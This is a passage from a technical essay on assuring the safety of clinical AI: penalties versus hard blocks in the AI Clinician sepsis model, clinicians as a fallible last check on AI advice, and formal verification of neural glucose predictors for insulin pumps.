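The last column is the failure on demand, which is the overall count of unsafe choices divided by 157,367, the sum of the points in scenarios A, B and D. Scenario C would add almost nothing because nearly all of its points also belong to A. B and D can overlap, so the true number of demands could be as low as about 148,000, which would raise the retrained model's failure rate to nearly 13%. The calculation uses the overall counts of unsafe choices because the scenario counts do not match them. The clinicians' four scenario counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than their overall count, and overlap may not explain the difference.

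Festor and colleagues correctly describe the result as a 12% reduction compared with clinicians, but the original model had already achieved more than half of that reduction. The penalty removed 1,150 unsafe choices out of 20,079, or about 6%.

Even the 12% failure rate overstates how well the penalty worked, because the original model already chose an acceptable dose at most of the dangerous points. The penalty could help only where the original model chose an unsafe dose. If retraining created no new unsafe choices, the penalty failed in 94% of those cases.

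The pooled rate is also much lower than the rate in the worst scenarios. Three-quarters of the dangerous points belong to B, where even clinicians rarely chose the unsafe dose. According to Festor and colleagues, the retrained model did better than clinicians in every scenario, so at most 2,986 of its unsafe choices can come from B. The other 16,000 or so must fall among the roughly 39,000 points in A, C and D. This means that for patients with very low blood pressure or too much fluid, the model still recommended what its own developers call an unsafe dose about 40% of the time, compared with a little under half the time for clinicians.

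All these counts come from the model's training data. They measure how well the penalty worked on cases it had already influenced, and it could work less well on new patients. The significance tests found the original model safer than clinicians in every scenario except C, but they treat repeated decisions about the same patient as independent.

### Why a penalty does not forbid anything

Suppose that in some state the original model values an unsafe dose *u* above the best safe dose *b*. After a 30-point penalty, and leaving aside any effect on later doses, it will still choose *u* whenever

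Q(*s*, *u*) − 30 > Q(*s*, *b*).

On the original scale, the 30-point penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival. The model will therefore still recommend the unsafe dose if it estimates that the dose raises the patient's chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points.

That might be sensible if the estimates were accurate, but they can be very rough. If a dose appears five times in a state and the true survival rate is 80%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 18 points, more than the penalty is worth. The algorithm also draws on what happens in later states, which reduces the noise somewhat, but chance alone could still outweigh the penalty in states with little data.

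Grouping patients may weaken the penalty further. The scenarios depend on a patient's exact blood pressure, but the original model groups patients into 750 states and gives everyone in a state the same dose. If the retrained model kept those states, and one in ten patients in a state had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment in that state would be only 3 points. A larger penalty would help with both problems, but it could also push the model away from good treatments for patients who were never in danger.

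A hard block would work differently. Ordinary code would read the patient's measurements, remove any dose that matched a scenario, and let the model choose the best of the rest:

recommended dose = the dose *a* with the highest Q(*s*, *a*) among those the rules permit.

The block would guarantee zero unsafe recommendations on the same 984,269 points, except where measurements were missing or wrong. An engineer could verify this as with the pump's low-glucose rule, and could also prove that the rules always leave at least one dose to recommend. Rules A and C apply only at pressures of 55 or below, and B and D only at 75 or above, so the two pairs never conflict. If B and D each remove the top level of one treatment, 16 of the 25 doses remain even when both apply. Imrie and colleagues suggest this kind of block, which they call post-shielding, for trained models that keep failing.

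Constrained reinforcement learning is a compromise between the two. The developer sets a maximum for the expected total of violations, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight during training to stay below it. The developer no longer has to find the weight by trial and error, but the limit applies to an average, so individual violations can still occur. Researchers have used insulin controllers to test whether such limits hold for patients outside the training data.

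### The case against hard rules

One good reason to hesitate before blocking a dose is that the thresholds are contested. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) point out that randomised trials found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that patients probably need individual targets that change over time. A block at 55 mmHg would treat patients at 54 and 56 mmHg differently, with little evidence that they differ. Because the thresholds are contested, Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison over a range of them.

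But the penalty uses the same thresholds as a block would. It differs only in letting the model make exceptions, which helps only if the model can identify the patients who need them. Festor and colleagues attribute many of the doctors' apparent errors to circumstances that the database does not record. The model therefore cannot base exceptions on those circumstances, but the doctor at the bedside can. Since the AI Clinician only gives advice, a block would stop it from suggesting a dose but would not stop the doctor from giving it, so a needless activation would do much less harm here than in an insulin pump.

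Komorowski and colleagues argue that devices that automatically adjust drugs to reach a set blood pressure merely automate what guidelines have recommended for decades, and do not determine how much fluid a patient needs or when to start vasopressors. If written rules could fully define safe care for sepsis, hospitals could follow them and would not need a learned model. This is a strong reason not to replace the model with rules, but a weak objection to a few limits at the extremes, because the model could still choose among the remaining doses.

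In the safety study, Festor and colleagues call the four choices "'obviously' dangerous", and if they are right, a model should never recommend them. But if doctors often had good reasons for them, the 18,929 choices are not all failures, and a lower count does not necessarily mean a safer model. Clinicians could settle the question by reviewing a sample of the cases in full, including the notes.

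### What old records can show about a new policy

Counting unsafe choices does not reveal whether patients would live longer. For that, both studies estimated the value of a policy that nobody had followed from records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is off-policy evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose the doses that the model would have chosen. At each step, the weight is multiplied by

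(probability that the model gives the recorded dose) / (probability that clinicians give it).

Few patients' treatment matches the model's recommendations at every step, and the average record has about 14 steps. Even if doctors agreed with the model half the time, independently at each step, a complete match would occur about once in 16,000 patients, and the 2018 validation set had 3,417 admissions. To avoid discarding nearly everyone, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining doses. If that 1% is split evenly over 24 doses, a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. A few patients can therefore dominate the estimate.

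Those patients may not be typical. In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians' own policy. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues explain that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They may be right, but the no-drug result shows that this method can rank an obviously bad policy above ordinary care. They also report that when they simulate patients under the doctors' policy, the model reproduces the recorded death rate almost exactly. This usefully checks how the model represents past care, but it does not test what would happen under different doses.

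The 2018 study tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for clinicians, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. Evidence from so many hospitals makes it less likely that the policy merely fits one hospital's habits, but it does not remove the main confounder. Doctors may depart furthest from usual doses in the patients who are hardest to treat, and those patients would die more often whatever the model recommended.

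Festor and colleagues report a median value of 90 for the retrained model, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for clinicians. They conclude that the penalty improved safety without substantially harming performance. On the original scale, however, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and 0 that half of them died. About 19% of patients in the 2018 training database died within 90 days, which corresponds to roughly 62 points before discounting. Either the scale changed between the studies or the estimates are far off.

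The drop from 99.5 to 90 is also ambiguous, because the value includes the penalties. One penalty for every three patients would account for the whole drop with survival unchanged, and so would a fall of nearly 5 percentage points in survival with no penalties. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on the reward function and that harsher penalties should lower it. To find out whether the penalty increased deaths, one would have to score both policies on survival alone, though the problem of unrepresentative patients would remain.

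### Later work with the system

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues said the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and Festor and colleagues still described it as a proof of concept in 2022. Since then, researchers have used it largely to study how doctors respond to advice. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes an experiment with 40 doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the model's doses for 24 patient scenarios.

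Other groups have trained similar models. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* compares several that choose from the same kind of 25-dose grid. Clinicians gave neither treatment about a quarter of the time, and every learned policy did so less often. The original AI Clinician also would have given vasopressors more often than doctors did in the 128 hospitals, 30% of the time compared with 17%. This agreement could mean that doctors undertreat sepsis, but it could equally reflect a bias that the models share because they learn by similar methods from similar records.

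A more recent study of doctors and AI advice, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), also estimates the value of its recommendations from past records. But it adds expert quality scores for the doses on its treatment grid, and these scores do not depend on the reward function used in training.

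## The clinician as the last check on unsafe advice

The AI Clinician only gives advice, so a doctor can refuse a dangerous dose that the training penalty failed to remove. Many safety cases for decision-support software rely on that refusal, which makes the doctor a safety override that can fail on demand like any other. Guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that the guidance rarely explains how to tell whether the oversight works.

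### Analysing the doctor as part of the system

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis that covers people and machines together. Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote the *STPA Handbook* for engineers who want to use it on real projects. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component does what its makers intended. For a system that recommends vasopressor doses, it would run as follows:

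1. List the losses, the outcomes to prevent. Here, a patient dies or suffers injury from a wrong dose.
2. List the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to a loss. One is that a patient whose blood pressure is already high receives a large dose.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get. The software recommends a dose, the doctor prescribes, the nurse sets the pump, and the monitor shows all of them the patient's blood pressure.
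4. Find the unsafe control actions by asking how each command in the diagram could cause a hazard.
5. Work out causal scenarios, the reasons a controller might act that way, such as missing feedback or a false belief about the patient.
6. Turn each unsafe action and its causes into requirements.

The fourth step uses the four types of unsafe control action listed in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020). They closely match the four ways an override can cause harm that the FDA asks pump makers to consider. The table applies them to a doctor's refusal of a large vasopressor dose.

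| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent when needed | The doctor accepts a large dose for a patient with high blood pressure | The last twenty recommendations were good, so the doctor has stopped checking | The screen shows current blood pressure beside the dose and highlights large changes |
| Given when not needed | The doctor refuses a dose that the patient needs | The doctor does not know that a colleague set a high blood-pressure target | The screen shows the target and the reason for it |
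| Wrongly timed | The doctor refuses after the infusion has started | The nurse sees the recommendation first | The pump accepts no recommended dose until the doctor confirms it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | After one bad recommendation, the doctor ignores the system even when blood pressure falls | Nothing prompts the doctor to reconsider | The system alerts the doctor again when blood pressure crosses a set limit |

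In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA to software that helps doctors diagnose disease from medical images. They analyzed five control actions: the software gives a diagnosis, the doctor asks for clarification, an explanation module responds, the doctor verifies the diagnosis, and the doctor makes the final decision. They found 22 scenarios that could cause 12 unsafe control actions, including a doctor failing to verify a diagnosis or dismissing the software altogether. They condensed these findings into six design guidelines, which call for clear explanations, visible confidence and system status, further explanation on request, prompts to think critically, a warning when explanations conflict, and a screen that does not overload the doctor.

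Some of the requirements are too vague to verify. One is that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the software, which nobody can test without deciding how much reliance is too much. The analysis also excludes poor data and algorithm failures, so it doesn't show how often a doctor would face a wrong diagnosis.

An older method, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), applies guide words such as "none", "more" or "late" to each step or flow in a process. Jia and colleagues examined the sepsis workflow in much this way. Hagiwara and colleagues consider HAZOP only moderately explicit about how people interact with AI, because it does not model feedback or how far a doctor trusts the software. They rate STPA higher and AMLAS, the method behind the AI Clinician's safety case, lower. These ratings are their judgement, since they did not compare the hazards each method found in the same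 system. HAZOP can find human errors, and the sepsis analysis included a nurse's faulty arithmetic. STPA's advantage is that it makes the analyst ask what the nurse or doctor believed at the time, and why.

### How the guidelines were validated

Hagiwara and colleagues tested one idea from their guidelines, that disagreement between explanations can be a sign that a doctor should look more carefully. For each of 40 images of moles and melanomas, they used two methods to highlight the parts that most influenced an image classifier. They scored agreement by dividing the area that both methods highlighted by the area that either did. A score of 1 means the two methods agree completely, and the researchers treated 0.4 or less as low agreement.

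The two methods that explain the output through image regions had a mean similarity score of 0.13, with a variance of 0.01. A warning for scores below 0.4 would therefore appear for at least four in five images, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the paper's illustrative case, the software is confident that an unusual mole is melanoma, but a "relatively low" score of 0.363, nearly three times the mean, prompts the doctor to check. A second pair of methods, which explain the output through concepts, agreed better, with a mean similarity of 0.70.

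Hagiwara and colleagues do not report whether the classifier was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed, which they would need to show for disagreement to be a useful warning. They acknowledge that several methods can agree on an explanation of the same wrong answer. They included no clinicians and leave user studies for later. The analysis is a reasonable list of what could go wrong between a doctor and diagnostic software, but we don't yet know whether following the guidelines would prevent any of it.

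### Doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit

A simulation at Imperial College London measured how often doctors stop unsafe advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 doctors, although the University of York's early description mentioned 40. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis and had a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a large screen, and could then change the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

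The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of an AI system that had done well on past records, though it had not been tested prospectively. Four of each doctor's six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, as in the sepsis safety study.

| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
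| Doctor would stop it or asked for a senior or second opinion | 92% | Not reported |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
| Mean change in vasopressor dose, µg/kg/min | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean change in fluid, mL an hour | 40 | 80 |

The doctors' failure on demand was therefore 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 25%. The paper's abstract gives a more favorable picture, reporting that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but only the 92% includes requests for another opinion. Doctors asked for one after 36% of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe recommendations must be between 36% and 65%.

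Counting every request for help as a success is also generous. Doctors had asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so some requests had nothing to do with the unsafe dose. Senior doctors are also an imperfect check, since those in the experiment let about 17% of unsafe recommendations through.

The doctors' high rate of refusing safe advice would matter more in practice, where unsafe advice should be rarer. If 2% of recommendations were unsafe, roughly the AI Clinician's share, and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, only about one refusal in 18 would be of an unsafe dose. Refusing a safe dose does little harm if the doctor's own choice is also safe. Still, the figures suggest that doctors often refuse advice because it differs from their own plan, and that habit would not protect a patient when the plan and the advice share a mistake.

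Stopping the advice also did not always remove its influence. Unsafe recommendations moved the vasopressor dose by 0.08 µg/kg/min on average, while doctors in the eye-tracking part of the experiment differed from their group's average by only 0.04 before seeing any advice. The shift seemed to come mostly from doctors who also asked for another opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of it. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse, following a script, tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, agreed to let the unsafe treatment go ahead.

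Failure rates in practice could well be higher. The doctors in the study were under no time pressure, a third of the advice was unsafe, and the unsafe doses were so extreme that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. A dose only somewhat too high would be harder to spot.

### Whether explanations helped

Every recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the system rated this dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the five most important patient measurements, and the three most influential training examples. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, almost entirely because they looked more at the recommendation itself. Average fixations per explanation rose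 from 75 to 94, but in such a small group that difference could be due to chance. The doctors also did not look back significantly more at the patient, monitor or chart.

The study by Nagendran and colleagues is weak evidence against explanations. Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not use them to see what was wrong with a particular dose. All the doctors saw the explanations, so we cannot tell how many would have stopped the advice without them. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. A safety case should therefore not treat doctors' approval of an explanation as evidence that it helps them catch errors. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which adding an explanation, good or bad, made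 advice more influential.

### Why the two failure rates do not multiply

The retrained AI Clinician chose an unsafe dose at about 12% of dangerous decision points, and doctors in the simulation let 17% of unsafe advice through. Multiplying these rates to estimate that about 2% of dangerous decisions would end in harm assumes that the doctors are no worse at catching unsafe advice in the cases where the model fails.

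The records from the previous section suggest otherwise. Suppose a doctor accepts an unsafe dose as often as doctors in those records gave one, and the model does no better than doctors in scenario B, where blood pressure is already high. Suppose also that the doctor's and the model's errors are independent within each column of this table.

| | Scenario B | Scenarios A, C and D | All dangerous points |
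|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous points | 76% | 24% | 100% |
| Model recommends an unsafe dose | 2.5% | 41% | 12.0% |
| Doctor would accept it | 2.5% | 48% | 13.7% |
| Both fail | 0.06% | 20% | 4.9% |

The model recommends an unsafe dose 12.0% of the time, and the doctor's overall failure rate is under 14%. If the two failures were independent, they would occur together 1.6% of the time, but the combined failure rate is 4.9%, about three times as high. Nearly all the joint failures involve patients with very low blood pressure or too much fluid. When the model recommends an unsafe dose, the doctor accepts it 41% of the time (4.9 ÷ 12.0). A safety case needs to use this figure rather than the doctor's average, because the doctor matters as a last check only when the earlier override has failed.

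The doctors probably had good reasons for some of the recorded choices, so these figures illustrate the effect of overlap and do not estimate how many patients would be harmed. The overlap arises because the model learned from the doctors' decisions.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) derive the general rule in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If the person and machine judge each case separately,

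P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails) + covariance.

The covariance measures whether cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person. In the table it is 3.3 percentage points, twice the product. Software engineers found the same problem in the 1980s. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program were each run on a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

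Cases that are hard for both the software and the reader also determine which software improvements are worth making. In an illustrative example from Strigini and colleagues, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult, and readers using the software miss 18.9% of all cancers. If the software made a tenth as many errors on the easy cancers, readers would still miss 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cancers would lower that to 17.1%.

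### How advice can weaken the check

Advice can also make the doctor's own judgement worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and overlook evidence against it. This bias is hard to measure because when a doctor and the software miss the same cancer, the software may have misled the doctor, or the cancer may be hard to see.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested whether readers miss cancers because the software fails to mark them or because the cancers are hard to see. They gave 20 mammogram readers 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark. The readers recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests. A second group of 19 readers saw the same cases without the software and did significantly better, especially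 on the cancers the software had missed. If those cancers had merely been difficult, both groups should have missed them equally often. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, so a difference in skill might explain part of the result.

Later experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Training doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT on six invented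 cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, those who received deliberately wrong advice were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate.

The intensive-care doctors resisted bad advice much better, perhaps because they had to choose their own doses first and the unsafe advice was extreme. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment and those who had not. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a comparison of all the notes could easily miss the chatbot's effect in the few cases where it is wrong.

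One possible remedy is to warn physicians about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of this with 72 physicians, in which half the cases came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who saw a traffic-light rating based on the judgements of three other language models reasoned significantly better than those who did not.

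The rating may work less well on errors that models make naturally, because different models often make the same errors. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed 11 of them. Pairs of systems passed or failed together 74% of the time, compared with an expected 67% if their failures had been independent. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong answer. In cases like these, the traffic light could be green even though the advice is wrong.

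### What doctors know that the model does not

Doctors can examine the patient, talk to the family and know what colleagues are planning, so they may catch errors that no model could detect from the record. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed intensive-care doctors and nurses and showed some of them the AI Clinician's advice for a real patient. One nurse objected to more fluid because the patient might already have too much and was passing little urine. A junior doctor would have wanted a second opinion from colleagues who could assess the whole clinical picture.

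Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors overlapped less with language models' errors than different models' errors did with each other. A doctor should therefore be a better second check than another model, at least when the doctor judges the case alone.

But doctors have to use what they know. The nurse's objection relied on urine output and fluid balance, which were both in the case description, so it came from better judgement rather than private information. The advantage can also disappear if the software sees the doctor's opinion first. In another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first.

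### Evidence for relying on the doctor

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how often its clinicians and a model are wrong on the same cases before it adopts the model. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and reviewers mark both against an agreed standard. Each case goes into one of four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong.

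In an example of 1,000 cases from Amoei and colleagues, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate, with a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. Checking this requires a large audit. Even if the errors were independent, only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases would be precise enough to pass, and 60% of those with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases.

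An audit of separate judgements cannot detect automation bias, so the hospital also needs to test clinicians while they use the system. The most useful test would present unsafe recommendations that the built-in override had missed, mixed with enough safe ones that clinicians do not expect trouble. It would include borderline doses and take place under a normal workload. The hospital should report results separately for the hardest groups of patients and count how often clinicians refuse safe advice.

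The number of trials a hospital needs depends on how low a miss rate it wants to claim in its safety case. If clinicians stopped every unsafe recommendation in 59 independent trials, the hospital could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5%. To claim that they miss fewer than 1%, it would need 299 trials without a miss. In the Imperial simulation, doctors missed 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations.

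## Proving properties of a learned glucose predictor

An insulin pump that suspends delivery on predicted low glucose often has to act at night, when nobody is awake to question the forecast. If the forecast is too high, the override does not trigger when needed, even if the rule that stops the pump is perfect. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) wrote a safety case for an artificial pancreas, a system that measures glucose and adjusts insulin automatically, using forecasts from a neural network. They also trained such a network and used formal verification to check whether its predictions agree with basic facts about the body, such as that insulin lowers glucose.

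### Arguing for the predictor separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits a claim about a whole system into claims about its parts. In its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The first component has property P whenever assumption A is true.
2. The second component makes A true.
3. Therefore, the two components together have property P.

This safety case makes separate claims about the dosing algorithm and the predictor. The first is that the dosing algorithm is safe and effective if the glucose predictions are accurate, and the second is that the predictor is itself safe and effective. This split is convenient because the dosing algorithm can be ordinary code. One of its requirements is to suspend insulin when an actual or predicted reading falls below a threshold, and engineers could prove that it meets this requirement in much the same way as they would for the pump's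 written rule.

The conclusion follows only if the predictor meets the assumption that the dosing algorithm relies on. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge of the method. A suspension rule needs an assumption like "whenever glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL in the next half hour, the forecast falls below 70 too". Bagheri and colleagues support their claim about the predictor with its average error and a list of physiological properties, neither of which implies that assumption.

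They also treat the dosing requirements, the sensor and the pump as already examined, and they do not develop the claim about how the predictor behaves once it is inside the device, which would involve checks during operation. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of systems that combine software with physical processes, found that many analyses seem to depend on reliable sensing without stating that assumption, and that explicit assumptions about neural networks are rare. The sensor that Kim and colleagues studied missed a third of lows, and a predictor that uses its readings would start from the same errors.

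### From physiology to formulas

The main requirement is an accurate forecast, which Bagheri and colleagues define as a root mean square error below 12 mg/dL. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count more than small ones. They divide accuracy into eight physiological requirements and translate each into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.

| | Requirement | Condition on the network |
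|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Glucose changes no faster than the body allows | Consecutive values differ by no more than a set amount |
| 1.2 | Meals directly affect glucose | After a large enough meal, some prediction reaches a set level |
| 1.3 | Exercise lowers glucose | None, because the data did not include exercise |
| 1.4 | Glucose changes soon after a large insulin dose | Some later prediction exceeds the first by a set amount |
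| 1.5 | Glucose starts to rise at a specific time after a meal | Some later prediction is higher than the first |
| 1.6 | Insulin takes time to act | After a large enough dose, every prediction is outside 70 to 180 mg/dL except the last |
| 1.7 | Insulin in the blood peaks after a specific time | The same as 1.6 |
| 1.8 | Insulin lowers glucose | After a large enough dose, some prediction is at or below a set level |

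Several formulas do not match the requirements they translate, although Bagheri and colleagues call the translation exact. In 1.4, only a rise counts, so a prediction that correctly falls by 30 mg/dL after a dose of insulin does not satisfy the condition. In 1.6, a patient whose glucose drifts down from 150 to 120 mg/dL after taking insulin violates the condition at the first step, so a perfect predictor would fail. These are validation errors. A verifier checks whatever formula it receives, so an engineer who saw only "violated" might blame the network rather than the formula.

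### How a verifier reaches an answer

To verify a network, an engineer specifies an input region and an output condition. For requirement 1.1, the region might be every one-hour history with glucose between 109 and 180 mg/dL, and the condition might be that no two consecutive predictions differ by more than 20. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) lists the possible answers as yes, no and unsure. A yes proves that the condition holds throughout the region. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which the engineer can run through the network to confirm.

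Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The quickest way to bound the output is interval bound propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through each operation in turn. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*).

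The output is obviously always 0. Suppose we want to prove that *y* is at least −0.5.

| Input range | Bounds on each ReLU(*x*) | Bounds on *y* | Proves *y* ≥ −0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | No |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Yes |

On the full range, the method subtracts the largest possible second term from the smallest possible first term, even though the two terms are always equal. This gives a lower bound of −1, but no input produces that value, so the method answers "unsure". Splitting the range in half makes each interval narrower, and because the two halves cover every input, proving the property on both proves it for the whole range. With *k* equal pieces, the bounds are −1/*k* and 1/*k*, so proving that *y* is at least −0.1 takes ten pieces, and no finite number of pieces is enough to prove that *y* is at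 least 0.

When every input range is split, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Bagheri and colleagues' predictor has 36 inputs, so cutting each range in half gives 2³⁶ boxes, or about 69 billion. Better methods track linear expressions in *x* instead of numbers, so that the two terms in the example cancel. They can also split on whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input through. A network with 16 ReLUs has at most 65,536 combinations of these ReLU states, while one with 192 has up to 6 × 10⁵⁷. Verifiers can rule out most combinations in large groups, but the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

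### What held and what failed

Bagheri and colleagues trained the predictor on simulated patients. It takes an hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals at five-minute intervals, and forecasts glucose at six points over the next 30 minutes. Its error was 3.03 mg/dL, well under their limit of 12 mg/dL. They then checked the physiological properties over the full range of values in the data, and the predictor violated all of the properties.

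They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error, and repeated the checks on a larger network. The table gives their published results. "Early" and "late" mean the first and last of the 12 time steps in the input hour.

| Property | Glucose inputs, mg/dL | 8 + 8 neurons | 128 + 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive values differ by at most 20 | 130–180 | Held | Held |
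| Consecutive values differ by at most 20 | 109–180 | Held | Held, after 16 days of computing |
| Early insulin dose: last forecast at most 230 | 212–230 | Failed | Held |
| Late insulin dose: last forecast at most 230 | 211–220 | Held | Held |
| Late insulin dose: last forecast below 220 | 212–222 | Held | Failed |
| Late meal: last forecast above 210 | 180 only | Failed | Held |
| Late meal: last forecast above 200 | 180 only | Held | Held |
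| Late meal: last forecast above 200 | 180–183 | Failed | Held |

No glucose input in the table is below 109 mg/dL, so these results don't cover patients who are already close to low glucose, when the suspension matters most. Some of the successes are also weaker than they look. In the fourth row, a network that ignored insulin and repeated the latest reading would pass, because every reading is already at or below 220. In the two rows where glucose is exactly 180, the insulin and meal inputs are also fixed, so the "region" is a single input and the proof amounts to running the network once.

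Bagheri and colleagues conclude that the physiology is hard to learn and that high accuracy does not show that a network is correct. The second conclusion is sound. The first is harder to judge from these checks, because a perfect predictor would also have failed some of the formulas. It is more informative that the two networks disagreed. Networks of different sizes had very similar average errors in their tests, yet a property that held for one could fail for the other, so a proof for one version of a predictor is no evidence about the next version.

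### More insulin should never raise the forecast

A better formula for "insulin lowers glucose" compares two forecasts for the same patient history, one with slightly more insulin. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) required that the forecast with more insulin never be higher, a property called monotonicity. To check it, they placed two copies of the network side by side, gave them identical inputs except for one insulin value, and used mixed-integer programming, an exact method, to look for the largest possible difference between the outputs. The tiny network above is the same check with no extra insulin, which is why crude interval bounds do badly on this kind of property.

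The networks forecast glucose an hour ahead from 30 minutes of readings and doses, and were trained on records from people with type 1 diabetes. The analysis allowed any glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dL that changed by at most 25 mg/dL in five minutes, and one insulin dose of up to 5 units. Two ordinary networks failed badly. In one, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the forecast by about 25 mg/dL.

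The failures also occurred with glucose histories from real patients. In one, glucose drifted from 81 to 72 mg/dL and then dropped to 43. The network forecast 181 for an hour later, and 208 if the patient had received another 0.1 units of insulin. A pump that relied on this forecast alone would not suspend insulin delivery, and a dosing algorithm that used it could add insulin to treat the falsely predicted high. A written rule based on the current reading would still stop the pump, which is a good reason to keep one alongside a learned trigger.

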